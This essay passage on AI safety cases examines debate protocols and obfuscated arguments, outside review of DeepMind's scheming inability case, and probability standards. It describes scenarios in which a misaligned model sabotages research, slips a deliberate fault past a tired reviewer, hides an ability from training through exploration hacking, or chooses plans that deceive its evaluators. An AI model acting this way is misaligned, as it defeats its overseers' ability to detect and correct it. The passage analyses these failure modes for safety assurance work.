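The stability assumption now rules out the other half, that sound arguments may look just like obfuscated ones, much as the two-fault system's claim was limited to missions with at most two faults. But the designers of that system knew from past experience how often faults occur, whereas Buhl and colleagues list it as an open question whether stability is a problem in practice. Nobody has accepted this doubt in the Assurance 2.0 sense either, because that would require an estimate of the risk. The evidence box is blank, so the claim and everything that depends on it are unsupported. Buhl and colleagues likewise write that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

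Even so, prover-estimator debate improved on ordinary debate by making failure easier to detect. In ordinary debate, an obfuscated argument produces a wrong answer that looks right. In prover-estimator debate, if Alice has no stable argument, her expected reward falls below a known threshold, so developers can see that training has not worked. Buhl and colleagues describe the protocol as returning no answer to such questions, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Developers get no such warning from a human simulator. But because the warning is based on an average, they could still miss a few bad answers among many good ones in prover-estimator debate.

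The deployment setting is supposed to make those few errors tolerable. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, gets one in 1,000 wrong on average, and needs five bad actions to sabotage a paper. If its mistakes are independent, it makes five or more in about 0.4 per cent of runs. But an agent that made five mistakes in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average, and it could sabotage 20 per cent of the papers. Buhl and colleagues are aware of this kind of danger and assume that each error does as much harm as possible. They also list coordination between runs as a defeater, and resetting the datacentre is meant to make such coordination harder. A developer with a measured error rate and a good argument against such coordination could ask a reviewer to accept the remaining errors as a residual doubt.

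### How a breaker could attack stability

A breaker needs only a question whose answer rests on a long chain of necessary steps, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. Such questions could easily come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that there may be questions their protocol can't resolve even when both debaters know the answer. That possibility is enough to defeat the claim that debate can draw out everything a model knows, though Christiano and colleagues had not expected debate to do that by itself.

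Beth Barnes took a similar view in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples from 2020. In Barnes's view, the difficulty had always been telling certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

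The builder can fall back on the narrower claim that debate rewards honesty when the honest answer has a stable argument. This is better than promising an honest reporter for every predictor except those with an unfamiliar Bayes net, because a debater can sometimes check whether an argument is stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a new protocol. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, which makes her lose at once, or choose a smaller claim to pursue.

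Suppose Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her conclusion. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive, because one bad paper would overturn it. If she claims that 66 support her when most of the 99 do not, at least a quarter of those 66 claims must be false. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If the argument has three levels like this one, his chance of following false claims all the way down is at least 1 in 64. About 300 debates would then catch a liar with 99 per cent probability, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 99³, or almost a million, claims at the bottom level.

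This brings debate closer to the breaker's standard. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But an honest Alice whose only argument is a 1,000-step chain also loses, unless the rules permit such sensitive arguments and the developers run the extra debates.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgements that any protocol of this type needs. They treat human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can ask for judgements but can't see how people arrive at them. Under that condition, being right at least 90 per cent of the time about the 1,000-step argument, whether or not it contains a flaw, takes at least 800 judgements. This partly answers the open research problem in the safety case. To do without stability, researchers would have to learn something about how people judge, or use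 some other structure in the problem. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

A breaker might do better to attack the conditions around stability. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks fine but the whole is invalid. Cross-examination, which lets an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, was introduced to stop this. Prover-estimator debate, which repairs a later counterexample, doesn't include cross-examination, so it leaves this older one open. The people at the bottom of the tree may also share a bias, in which case even M would give wrong answers.

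Honest answers may not be enough for safety, either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debaters that behave honestly and follow the rules but still leak information through the transcript. A reviewer would have to record this as a separate defeater, because proving that the agent tells the truth does not address it.

### Training real debaters

The safety case's first claim, that training produces good debaters, has less support than the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent in the main runs, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all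 close to 50 per cent.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn by gradient descent, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. That is hard to judge because the models were small and the debates short, both of which they list as limitations. They also say that their results don't refute the protocol, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment gives a reviewer reason to doubt that a good Bob is easy to train, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

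Other forms of debate have done better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a weaker model grades a stronger model's answers more accurately after hearing a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker judge supervised a stronger model on mathematics, and debate made the stronger model less likely to exploit the judge's mistakes. But the stronger model's accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieved, and the researchers warn that a judge may find persuasive nonsense harder to spot where there is no clear right answer. The agent in the safety case would often work on questions of that kind, such as which experiment to run next.

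*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising stronger AI systems should centre on learning. Most of the theory concerns whether an honest debater has a winning strategy. To complete the safety case, a developer would also have to show that training finds that strategy. Buhl and colleagues identify exploration hacking as an obstacle, in which a model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. They don't yet know how to rule this out.

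## Counterexamples in a review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published one for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addresses scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and some of their objections were counterexamples from history.

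### Two abilities, both required

DeepMind does not argue that Gemini has good goals, which would be very hard to show. It claims that the model, when people use it inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
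2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about AI models and how people deploy and oversee them, using those facts to pursue a goal, and finding out more. The argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, the model lacks at least one of them, and so it will not cause severe harm. This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

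DeepMind's evidence that Gemini lacks these abilities comes from tests. The reviewers weighed the results by comparing likelihoods, as Good's measure does. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini does badly at such tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. They gave no figures because the likelihoods would have been too subjective.

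The historical counterexamples concern the other premise, that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. For stealth, DeepMind argued by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so DeepMind reasoned that an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, it cited two works as expert consensus. The reviewers found that one of them, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also describes alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

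Because the model needs both abilities to do severe harm, the argument rules out such harm in three of the four possible cases. The reviewers had an objection to each of the three:

| Stealth | Situational awareness | DeepMind's argument | Reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Severe harm is possible | None |
| Yes | No | Severe harm is ruled out | People might give the model the information it lacks |
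| No | Yes | Severe harm is ruled out | People who agree with what the model is doing might let it continue |
| No | No | Severe harm is ruled out | Somebody might give the model too much access by mistake |

The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, so that the whole case would not fail if one claim were in doubt. That would not answer the objection in the table's last row.

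### Six reviewers and twenty defeaters

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield helped develop, and he also helped design the review. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started, and it could comment on a draft near the end.

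Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's opinion. Even at this stage, they found the case incomplete. They then listed defeaters for every step and built three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. Their final list has 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had noted itself. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses.

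In some ways the reviewers worked like a breaker. They set out to show the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that they are right. In the counter-case about DeepMind's tests, any one of six objections would be enough if it was strong. The reviewers tried to show only that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm, not that it would happen.

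### A computer outage and a trading loss

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

The reviewers call both incidents rebutting counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires expert stealth. In each, people had access to a system in which a single change could do enormous damage, and the usual checks failed even though no one used skilled concealment. The incidents bear most directly on a premise DeepMind used to support the stealth requirement: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary staff can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, an AI system with ordinary stealth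 might be able to as well.

DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing the analogy with employees. Under Assurance 2.0, this gap alone leaves the premise unsupported and the case incomplete. The counterexamples, including CrowdStrike, are meant to show that the premise is also false.

### How much harm is severe

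DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case, so the reviewers wrote their own definition, drawing on a New York law and a British security agency's risk scale. Their definition covers losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, so it can't refute a claim about severe harm. At most, it shows that ordinary checks can fail and lead to large financial losses.

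The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. The article they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its title, which is an upper estimate rather than a minimum, but the outage was worldwide, so the total was presumably well over $1 billion.

DeepMind could still object that a day of crashed computers might not meet the threshold for severe harm. In another paper, its researchers described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide exactly where they begin.

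Two people who had worked on the review later joined several colleagues to write *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), which examines whether an imaginary robotics company could reuse DeepMind's case. The company's limit for financial harm was lower, at $10 million, and Knight Capital lost 46 times that. Whether the incident is a counterexample therefore depends on where the limit is set, which nobody had agreed in advance.

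### Whether an accident can refute a claim about scheming

DeepMind was mainly worried about a model that deliberately does harm and hides what it is doing, whereas CrowdStrike crashed people's computers and Knight Capital lost its own money by accident.

The premise about humans under default oversight doesn't mention intentions, so if the CrowdStrike outage was severe harm, it refutes the premise as worded. The top claim doesn't mention scheming either, although the rest of DeepMind's paper often refers to "severe harm via scheming". The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. If so, a well-meaning but careless model that caused an outage like CrowdStrike's would refute the top claim.

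The narrower claim, that a scheming model needs expert stealth, is harder to refute with an accident. The outage shows that a harmful change can get past the people who are supposed to check it, but not that someone could plan such a change and remain undetected. The reviewers' inference is still reasonable, because people who check an update mostly look at the update rather than its author's motives. If they miss an accidental fault, they could also miss the same fault introduced deliberately.

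However, famous accidents are a biased sample. Software companies make a huge number of changes, and most mistakes do little damage. A saboteur who can't rely on luck has to find a fault that will escape notice and cost billions, which may take considerable skill. But that skill might be in programming rather than concealment, in which case DeepMind's stealth requirement would still be wrong. The CrowdStrike outage seems to be an undercutting defeater for the narrower claim. It weakens the argument from human employees to a stealth requirement, but doesn't show that a scheming model could do without stealth.

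DeepMind could also reply that the companies lacked the ordinary oversight its premise assumes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later charged Knight Capital with violating its market access rule, so the firm's controls may have been worse than normal. But if oversight counts as "default" only when it works, the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict what oversight at a particular company will catch.

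The reviewers briefly mention a third example, Société Générale, without giving figures. They presumably mean the 2008 affair in which a trader's concealed bets lost the French bank billions of euros. This looks like the best of the three examples, because the loss was large and the concealment was deliberate. But DeepMind allows that the most skilled humans can get past oversight, so the example refutes its premise only if someone less skilled could have done the same. The reviewers say that none of the three cases involved concealment at the level of the most skilled humans, but they give no argument for this.

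### What a breaker would say

A breaker could invent a counterexample without searching the historical record. Suppose a misaligned model with no special talent for concealment is helping to maintain a large cloud service and deliberately writes a serious fault into a routine change. The tired engineer who checks the change misses the fault, and the resulting outage costs $5 billion. This story is consistent and physically possible, so it refutes the claim that severe harm through scheming always requires expert stealth.

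The story fits the claim exactly because the breaker wrote it to fit:

| Example | Loss | Above $1 billion | Deliberate and covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $2 billion or more in the UK, according to the reviewers | Yes | No |
| Knight Capital | More than $460 million | No | No |
| Société Générale | Billions of euros | Yes | Yes |
| Breaker's story | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |

DeepMind could not reply that tired engineers rarely miss such faults. It could try to argue that the story contradicts itself, because a model that gets a harmful change past a reviewer has top human-level stealth, however the story describes its abilities. The reviewers complained that DeepMind had not defined "top human-level stealth" precisely. If it means "enough stealth to get past the oversight", no counterexample to the stealth requirement is possible. But DeepMind would then have to show that Gemini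 could not get past the oversight even when reviewers are tired, which is a much stronger claim than saying it is less stealthy than the best humans.

The reviewers also invented scenarios. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant broad access, a colleague approves a change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely, and a cloud service used by airlines and hospitals fails. The assistant could cause this with only the ability to write code, though stealth and situational awareness would help. Unlike a breaker, the reviewers then rated the scenario's plausibility, which they judged moderate unless the company added further protection.

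Historical incidents are most useful to an assurance reviewer here. An invented outage is hard to dismiss as far-fetched when it closely resembles what happened to CrowdStrike's customers. The breaker describes a similar outage caused on purpose, and the real accident makes that story credible. An engineer would also need to know how often such an outage would happen before accepting the risk, which neither the story nor the accident shows.

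### Whether the case could stand with open defeaters

DeepMind listed some defeaters itself. For example, a company might supervise AI systems less closely than it supervises its staff, to save money, and the tests might underestimate what the model can do. DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It meant the case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months.

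The reviewers disagreed. They assumed that DeepMind regarded these defeaters as acceptable residual risks, and pointed out that it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. By their rule, nobody can accept a case's residual risks while it still has unmitigated defeaters.

Taken literally, this rule is stricter than Assurance 2.0, which allows residual doubts. The reviewers probably meant the milder version in their advice to developers, that a case with unmitigated defeaters can't support a deployment unless it includes an argument for accepting the risk. DeepMind published its doubts, which made it far more open than the people who compiled the Nimrod's safety case, but it still had not shown that the risks were small.

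How serious this is depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment or had written it as exploratory research, and they held it to the standard for a deployment. In the project with the imaginary robotics company, the draft safety case also had many open defeaters, so the researchers changed the decision from whether to deploy a coding agent to whether to pay for more safety work. A research paper can presumably leave doubts open too, since it doesn't have to justify a deployment.

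The reviewers also distrusted "for now" because the developer is working to improve the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, as do the planning and creativity that stealth requires. They wanted DeepMind to say what observation would invalidate the case. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* later reported a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models compared with Gemini 2.5. This finding concerns the models' inclinations rather than their abilities, but it is a reason not to apply the old case to newer models.

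The August 2026 project was more pessimistic. Its researchers called DeepMind's case unsound. They also thought it was arguably not an inability argument, because it depends on DeepMind's oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. They expected that even genuine inability arguments would no longer work for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

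### Google's revised rules

DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Google changed its rules for accepting this kind of risk on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the reviewers' paper, so the change was not a response to the paper's publication.

The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment. The 2026 version introduces a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Below the threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities it would need, the same reasoning as in the 2025 safety case. At or above it, Google must judge either that safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would create such a risk. Google requires this judgement only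 before external deployment and high-risk internal deployment.

This is closer to what the reviewers wanted, because it requires someone to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The threshold is still unclear, however. A model reaches it when serious damage to human control "cannot be ruled out". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new rules, calls this definition notably vague and asks which tests would determine whether a model meets it.

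### The safety engineers' complaint

Several of Feakins and colleagues' complaints about AI safety cases apply to DeepMind's, though they do not discuss it. Their main complaint is that alignment researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but cannot appeal to that record if they leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

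The reviewers particularly object that DeepMind's case lacks evidence from before deployment and relies almost entirely on tests of the finished model. In aerospace, they write, engineers consider a system safe because of the decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. The reviewers also want evidence about how the company controls changes to the model, who has the authority to stop a deployment, and whether anyone independent has checked the testing tools.

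Other criticisms concern how carefully the work was done. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case template for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. The reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's diagram. Feakins and colleagues also object to an influential proposal that people should review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because Haddon-Cave meant his Risk Cases to replace safety cases.

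An alignment researcher could defend that proposal. If a risk case is an argument that a system is dangerous, it serves much the same purpose as the reviewers' three counter-cases. The reviewers took the idea of counter-cases from assurance guidance that Bloomfield had co-written.

The demand for evidence from all of development is harder to dismiss, but an alignment researcher could say it would achieve less for AI than for aircraft. Developers don't choose how a trained model reasons the way engineers choose how an engine works, so they could document every stage perfectly and still end up with a human simulator. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, to struggle with general-purpose neural networks.

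They also raise a difficulty with the usual calculation of risk. An existential catastrophe would be so harmful that even a negligible chance of a model causing one appears to make the risk infinite. They answer with the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, which lets people stop adding precautions once more would take money and effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An alignment researcher could reply that if the possible loss really is infinite, no precaution is out of proportion, so under the rule nobody could ever stop. To use the rule, somebody has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or treat its probability as zero, and the people who would suffer the consequences may not agree with either choice.

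Some alignment researchers would rather not use safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thinks that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply to him that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that engineers have long made the same criticism of bad safety cases.

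The engineers' strongest argument is for careful definitions. Alignment researchers have no reason to resist this, since a breaker also has to make a counterexample precise. If DeepMind had included "losses above $1 billion" and "through scheming" in its top claim, it would have been obvious that Knight Capital's loss was too small and that CrowdStrike's outage involved no schemer. The breaker's story about the cloud service would have met both conditions.

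## What each standard gains and loses in translation

A breaker and DeepMind's reviewers could use the same cloud outage to attack the same premise and reach different verdicts. The breaker can stop once the story is consistent and physically possible, but the reviewers still have to ask how often such an outage would happen. The same difference runs through all seven cases. These are the main doubts in each and what they attack:

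| Doubt | Target | Kind of defeater | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third fault occurs | The step from "safe with up to two faults" to "safe" | Undercutting | Low, with design reasons and past experience behind the estimate |
| Fuel ignites in the Nimrod's dry bay | The claim that the aircraft is safe | Rebutting | Rated "improbable" on false grounds |
| The reporter is a human simulator | The step from easy questions to hard ones | Undercutting | Unknown |
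| A lie detector fails outside its tests | The step from planted lies to real use | Undercutting | Measured for some planted lies, unknown for tampering that people can't recognise |
| A huge predictor makes honesty expensive | The premise that an honest reporter is smaller | Undermining | Low for the story about atoms and fields |
| A long argument hides one false step | The rule that a capable opponent finds any flaw | Undercutting | Shown in experiments, unknown in practice |
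| A model without expert stealth causes a huge outage | The premise that severe harm requires such stealth | Rebutting or undercutting, depending on the wording | Moderate, because a similar accident has happened |

The verdicts are as follows:

| Doubt | Worst-case review | Assurance | What could change the assurance verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third fault | Rejects "safe whatever happens" but not "safe with at most two faults" | Accepts the doubt if the risk is small | Signs that parts fail together, or longer missions |
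| Nimrod fire | Rejects | Should have kept the hazard open | Leak records, or a repair that removes the hot pipe |
| Human simulator | Rejects | Unsupported | A measured rate of simulators |
| Lie detector | Rejects | Might accept it for one tested model and use | Retraining the model, or failures on lies that nobody planted |
| Huge predictor | Rejects | Open until someone knows the sizes | A working direct translator to measure |
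| Hidden false step | Rejects ordinary debate but not every narrower claim | Unsupported | Evidence that real questions have stable arguments |
| Huge outage | Rejects | Unsupported | An estimate of how often it would happen, and a definition of severe harm |

The two standards lead to different verdicts less often than their rules suggest. The human simulator, ordinary debate and DeepMind's premise pass neither standard, although the breaker calls the claim false and the engineer usually calls it unsupported. The verdicts clearly differ on the third fault, where engineers can argue from a design and a service record. They might also differ on a lie detector that researchers have tested thoroughly on one model.

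The standards differ more in what it takes to change a verdict. An engineer may change a verdict after seeing a leak record, a measurement or a repair. A breaker changes one only if someone finds a contradiction in the scenario, or alters the strategy or the claim so that the scenario is no longer a counterexample.

### The two rules

Write S for a strategy and W for the set of admissible scenarios. Worst-case review accepts S only if

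for every scenario w in W, S gives no clearly bad result in w.

For assurance, number the remaining doubts from 1 to n. Let pᵢ be the probability that doubt i is justified and leads to harm, and let hᵢ be the size of that harm. Reviewers accept the system only if

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ < T,

where T is the threshold for tolerable risk. This is a simplification, because Bloomfield and Rushby also forbid engineers to accept a suspicion that a step in the reasoning is wrong, however small its p.

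W includes scenarios that nobody has thought of, whereas the sum includes only doubts on the list. In practice, though, a breaker can only raise scenarios they have thought of. One counterexample shows that a strategy breaks the first rule, but a hundred failed attempts to find one don't show that the strategy satisfies it, so the builder needs a general argument. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) similarly argues that no finite set of tests can establish how often a general-purpose AI system fails, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited.

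If people treat some harm as infinite, the second rule becomes much like the first, because any probability above zero pushes the total over the threshold. But worst-case review isn't always stricter. Suppose a builder proves that a training method yields an honest reporter in every admissible scenario, and a company then runs an outdated copy of the training code. The proof still holds, so the breaker has no counterexample to the method, but an engineer would refuse to approve the reporter because it was trained with outdated code.

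### A counterexample in an assurance case

The breaker defeated the size penalty with a predictor that represents the world as atoms or fields, which makes a direct translator larger than a human simulator. An engineer would attach this counterexample to one premise, that an honest reporter is smaller. Claims that don't depend on the premise, such as "the labels are correct", would be unaffected. The engineer would also record how much harm a dishonest reporter could do in this use.

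Developers would also rank the counterexample among other defeaters. Barrett and colleagues propose that they decide which defeaters to tackle first by considering how much each could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to turn out justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. Based on the work required, an engineer might start with the counterexample to the computation penalty, because a clever enough dataset could answer it. Resolving the counterexample about size would first require building a direct translator. A breaker has no reason to rank the two, since each is enough to defeat the strategy it targets.

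Alignment research would gain from a written record. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainty in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and Navaie coded it alone, but Navaie's separate audit of eight papers had similar results, with scores near zero for structured lists of uncertainties and for estimates of the remaining risk. Researchers in this field seem to admit doubts in prose, but they rarely record them in a form that somebody else could check off.

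### What a breaker leaves blank

Gohar and colleagues designed a defeater card that illustrates what such a record needs. They derived 16 criteria from the literature and arranged the card's fields under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

One worked example is a drone that flies out of its operator's sight and detects other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and radio signals. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. According to the card, if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors, and the drone switches back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions, typically in glare or partial cloud. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, but it isn't available on every airframe. The defeater's status is "open".

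Here is how far the breaker's story about the huge predictor would fill the same card:

| Question | What the breaker supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The premise under attack and a precise story of how it fails | Nothing much |
| Why does it matter? | The reasoning and its assumptions | Severity and likelihood |
| Who raised it? | Nothing, because the story has to stand on its own | The expertise of the people who raised it and reviewed it |
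| When does it arise? | A trigger: the predictor's picture of the world becomes too detailed | How often this happens, and at what stage of development |
| Where does it arise? | The reporter | The particular system and its operating conditions |
| How can people deal with it? | Nothing, because repairs are the builder's job | Monitoring, mitigation, the limits of both, and the risk that remains |

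The breaker does best on specificity, where engineers often do badly. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters are too vague to be useful and basically amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A breaker who offered such a vague counterexample would immediately lose the round.

Some of the blanks are there because the system doesn't exist yet, so filling them in from an existing system loses part of the objection. Suppose an engineer examines today's predictor, finds that it represents rooms as solid objects, and marks the defeater "does not apply". That may be correct for this predictor, but the breaker objected to using the strategy on every future predictor, and the new entry no longer covers those. Gohar and colleagues' card partly remedies this with a field for events that should reopen a defeater, including ones that haven't happened yet. The engineer could write "any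 larger predictor" there. They add that current assurance frameworks typically have no way to return to such speculative doubts.

The other loss is protection against bad estimates. A breaker would have ignored the Nimrod's rating for fuel leaks, for example. Gohar and colleagues warn that even with their cards, people could practise "defeater hacking", such as by misclassifying serious doubts. Calling a doubt unlikely is an easy way to do this, but it doesn't work in a worst-case review, where even unlikely doubts count.

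Honest estimates can be unreliable too. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of language models to estimate how likely eight defeaters of a cybersecurity safety case were to turn out justified. Seven estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent. The eighth, 19 per cent, was for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, which is the defeater closest to what a breaker worries about. The estimates varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but any bias the models share will affect every run. The panel had done well on a selected set of forecasting questions, but people could look up the outcomes of those questions.

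Barrett and colleagues also ran into a circular problem with new kinds of cyberattack. Developers can't test a model for an attack nobody has imagined, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. That monitoring might be too slow, and Assurance 2.0 requires an estimate of the resulting risk before anyone accepts that doubt. But the estimate depends on how harmful and common the unimagined attacks are. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand unforeseen attacks.

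### One deceptive plan in a million

A likelihood can be accurate and still be the wrong number for the card. Suppose one plan in a million would deceive the people or the model evaluating it. That sounds like a doubt an engineer could accept. But the SmartVault searches through many plans, and if it examines ten million independent ones, the probability that at least one is deceptive is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

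| Plans examined | Chance that at least one is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

On average, ten million plans include ten deceptive ones. Something goes wrong only if the planner chooses one of them, which depends on how the honest plans score.

If the planner takes the plan with the highest score, it chooses a deceptive one whenever that plan looks better to the evaluator than every honest plan. This may never happen on an easy job, such as guarding a diamond nobody is trying to steal, because plenty of honest plans will get a perfect score. If 990 honest plans and 10 deceptive plans tie for first place and the planner picks among them at random, the chance of deception is 1 per cent. Against a very good thief, there may be no honest plan that keeps the diamond safe, but a forged video can still show it in perfect condition.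 Only the ten deceptive plans would then get the top score, so the planner would choose one of them.

Some planners stop at the first plan that scores well enough. If a fraction d of all plans are deceptive and pass, and a fraction h are honest and pass, the chance that the planner stops at a deceptive one is

d / (d + h).

If one plan in a million is deceptive and passes, and one in a thousand is honest and passes, about 0.1 per cent of passing plans are deceptive. If the task is so hard that only one plan in 100 million is honest and passes, the figure is 99 per cent, even though deceptive plans are just as rare as before.

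Real searches don't draw plans independently. A planner that makes small changes to one good plan may examine ten million near-copies without finding a deceptive one. A planner that keeps moving towards higher scores may reach a deceptive plan much sooner than random sampling would. The calculation still shows that an engineer needs to know the probability that the chosen plan is deceptive, which can be nearly one even when the probability for a random plan is one in a million.

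Shlegeris argues that what matters with trained models is how common the harmful ones are. This doesn't apply to a planner, because it selects plans that will win approval, and deception is one way to win it. An assurance case can account for this by including the size of the search and the difficulty of the task in its estimate, but the method doesn't require this, whereas a breaker would raise the deceptive plan without calculating anything.

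Rare failures can also add up even when nothing selects for them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. At two billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion queries would happen about twice a day.

### What it costs to use probabilities

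Barrett and colleagues examined what a numerical standard requires, using a small piece of a cybersecurity safety case. Its main claim is that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one day after that. Each narrower claim has evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is good enough. A further side-claim states that the three narrower claims together establish the main claim. The standard therefore requires seven numbers, one for each of the three narrower claims and four side-claims.

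They combined the numbers in two ways. One adds up the doubts, like the limit that Bloomfield and Rushby derived for residual doubts. If every component has the same probability p, the confidence in the main claim is at least

1 − 7(1 − p) = 7p − 6.

For this to be 95 per cent, p has to be 0.99286. The other method assumes that the components are independent and multiplies their probabilities, so p⁷ = 0.95 and p is 0.99270. Either way, the developer needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component.

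Overall confidence falls quickly when the evidence is weaker. In their first illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned confidences of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to the three pieces of evidence. With the side-claims included, multiplying the confidences gave an overall confidence of 20 per cent, and summing the doubts gave zero.

A complete safety case has far more than seven components. With 70, each would need 99.93 per cent to reach the same 95 per cent overall, and even 95 per cent may not be enough if the possible harm is severe. Such a figure seems very hard to justify for a claim like "monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day".

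The arithmetic also lowers confidence when an engineer spells out an argument more carefully. Suppose an engineer replaces one vague step, rated at 99 per cent, with five explicit steps rated at 99 per cent each. The argument is now easier to check, but confidence in it has fallen to 95 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers compensate by adjusting the result by hand, which brings back the personal judgement that the numbers were meant to constrain. They recommend such totals mainly for less critical systems and doubt that absolute figures are reliable.

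Barrett and colleagues say that their result depends on the structure of the argument, in which every component has to hold. Separate arguments for the same claim would help. If two independent arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 96 per cent. Independence matters a lot here, because two arguments that rely on the same test set, or on the same small team, could easily fail together.

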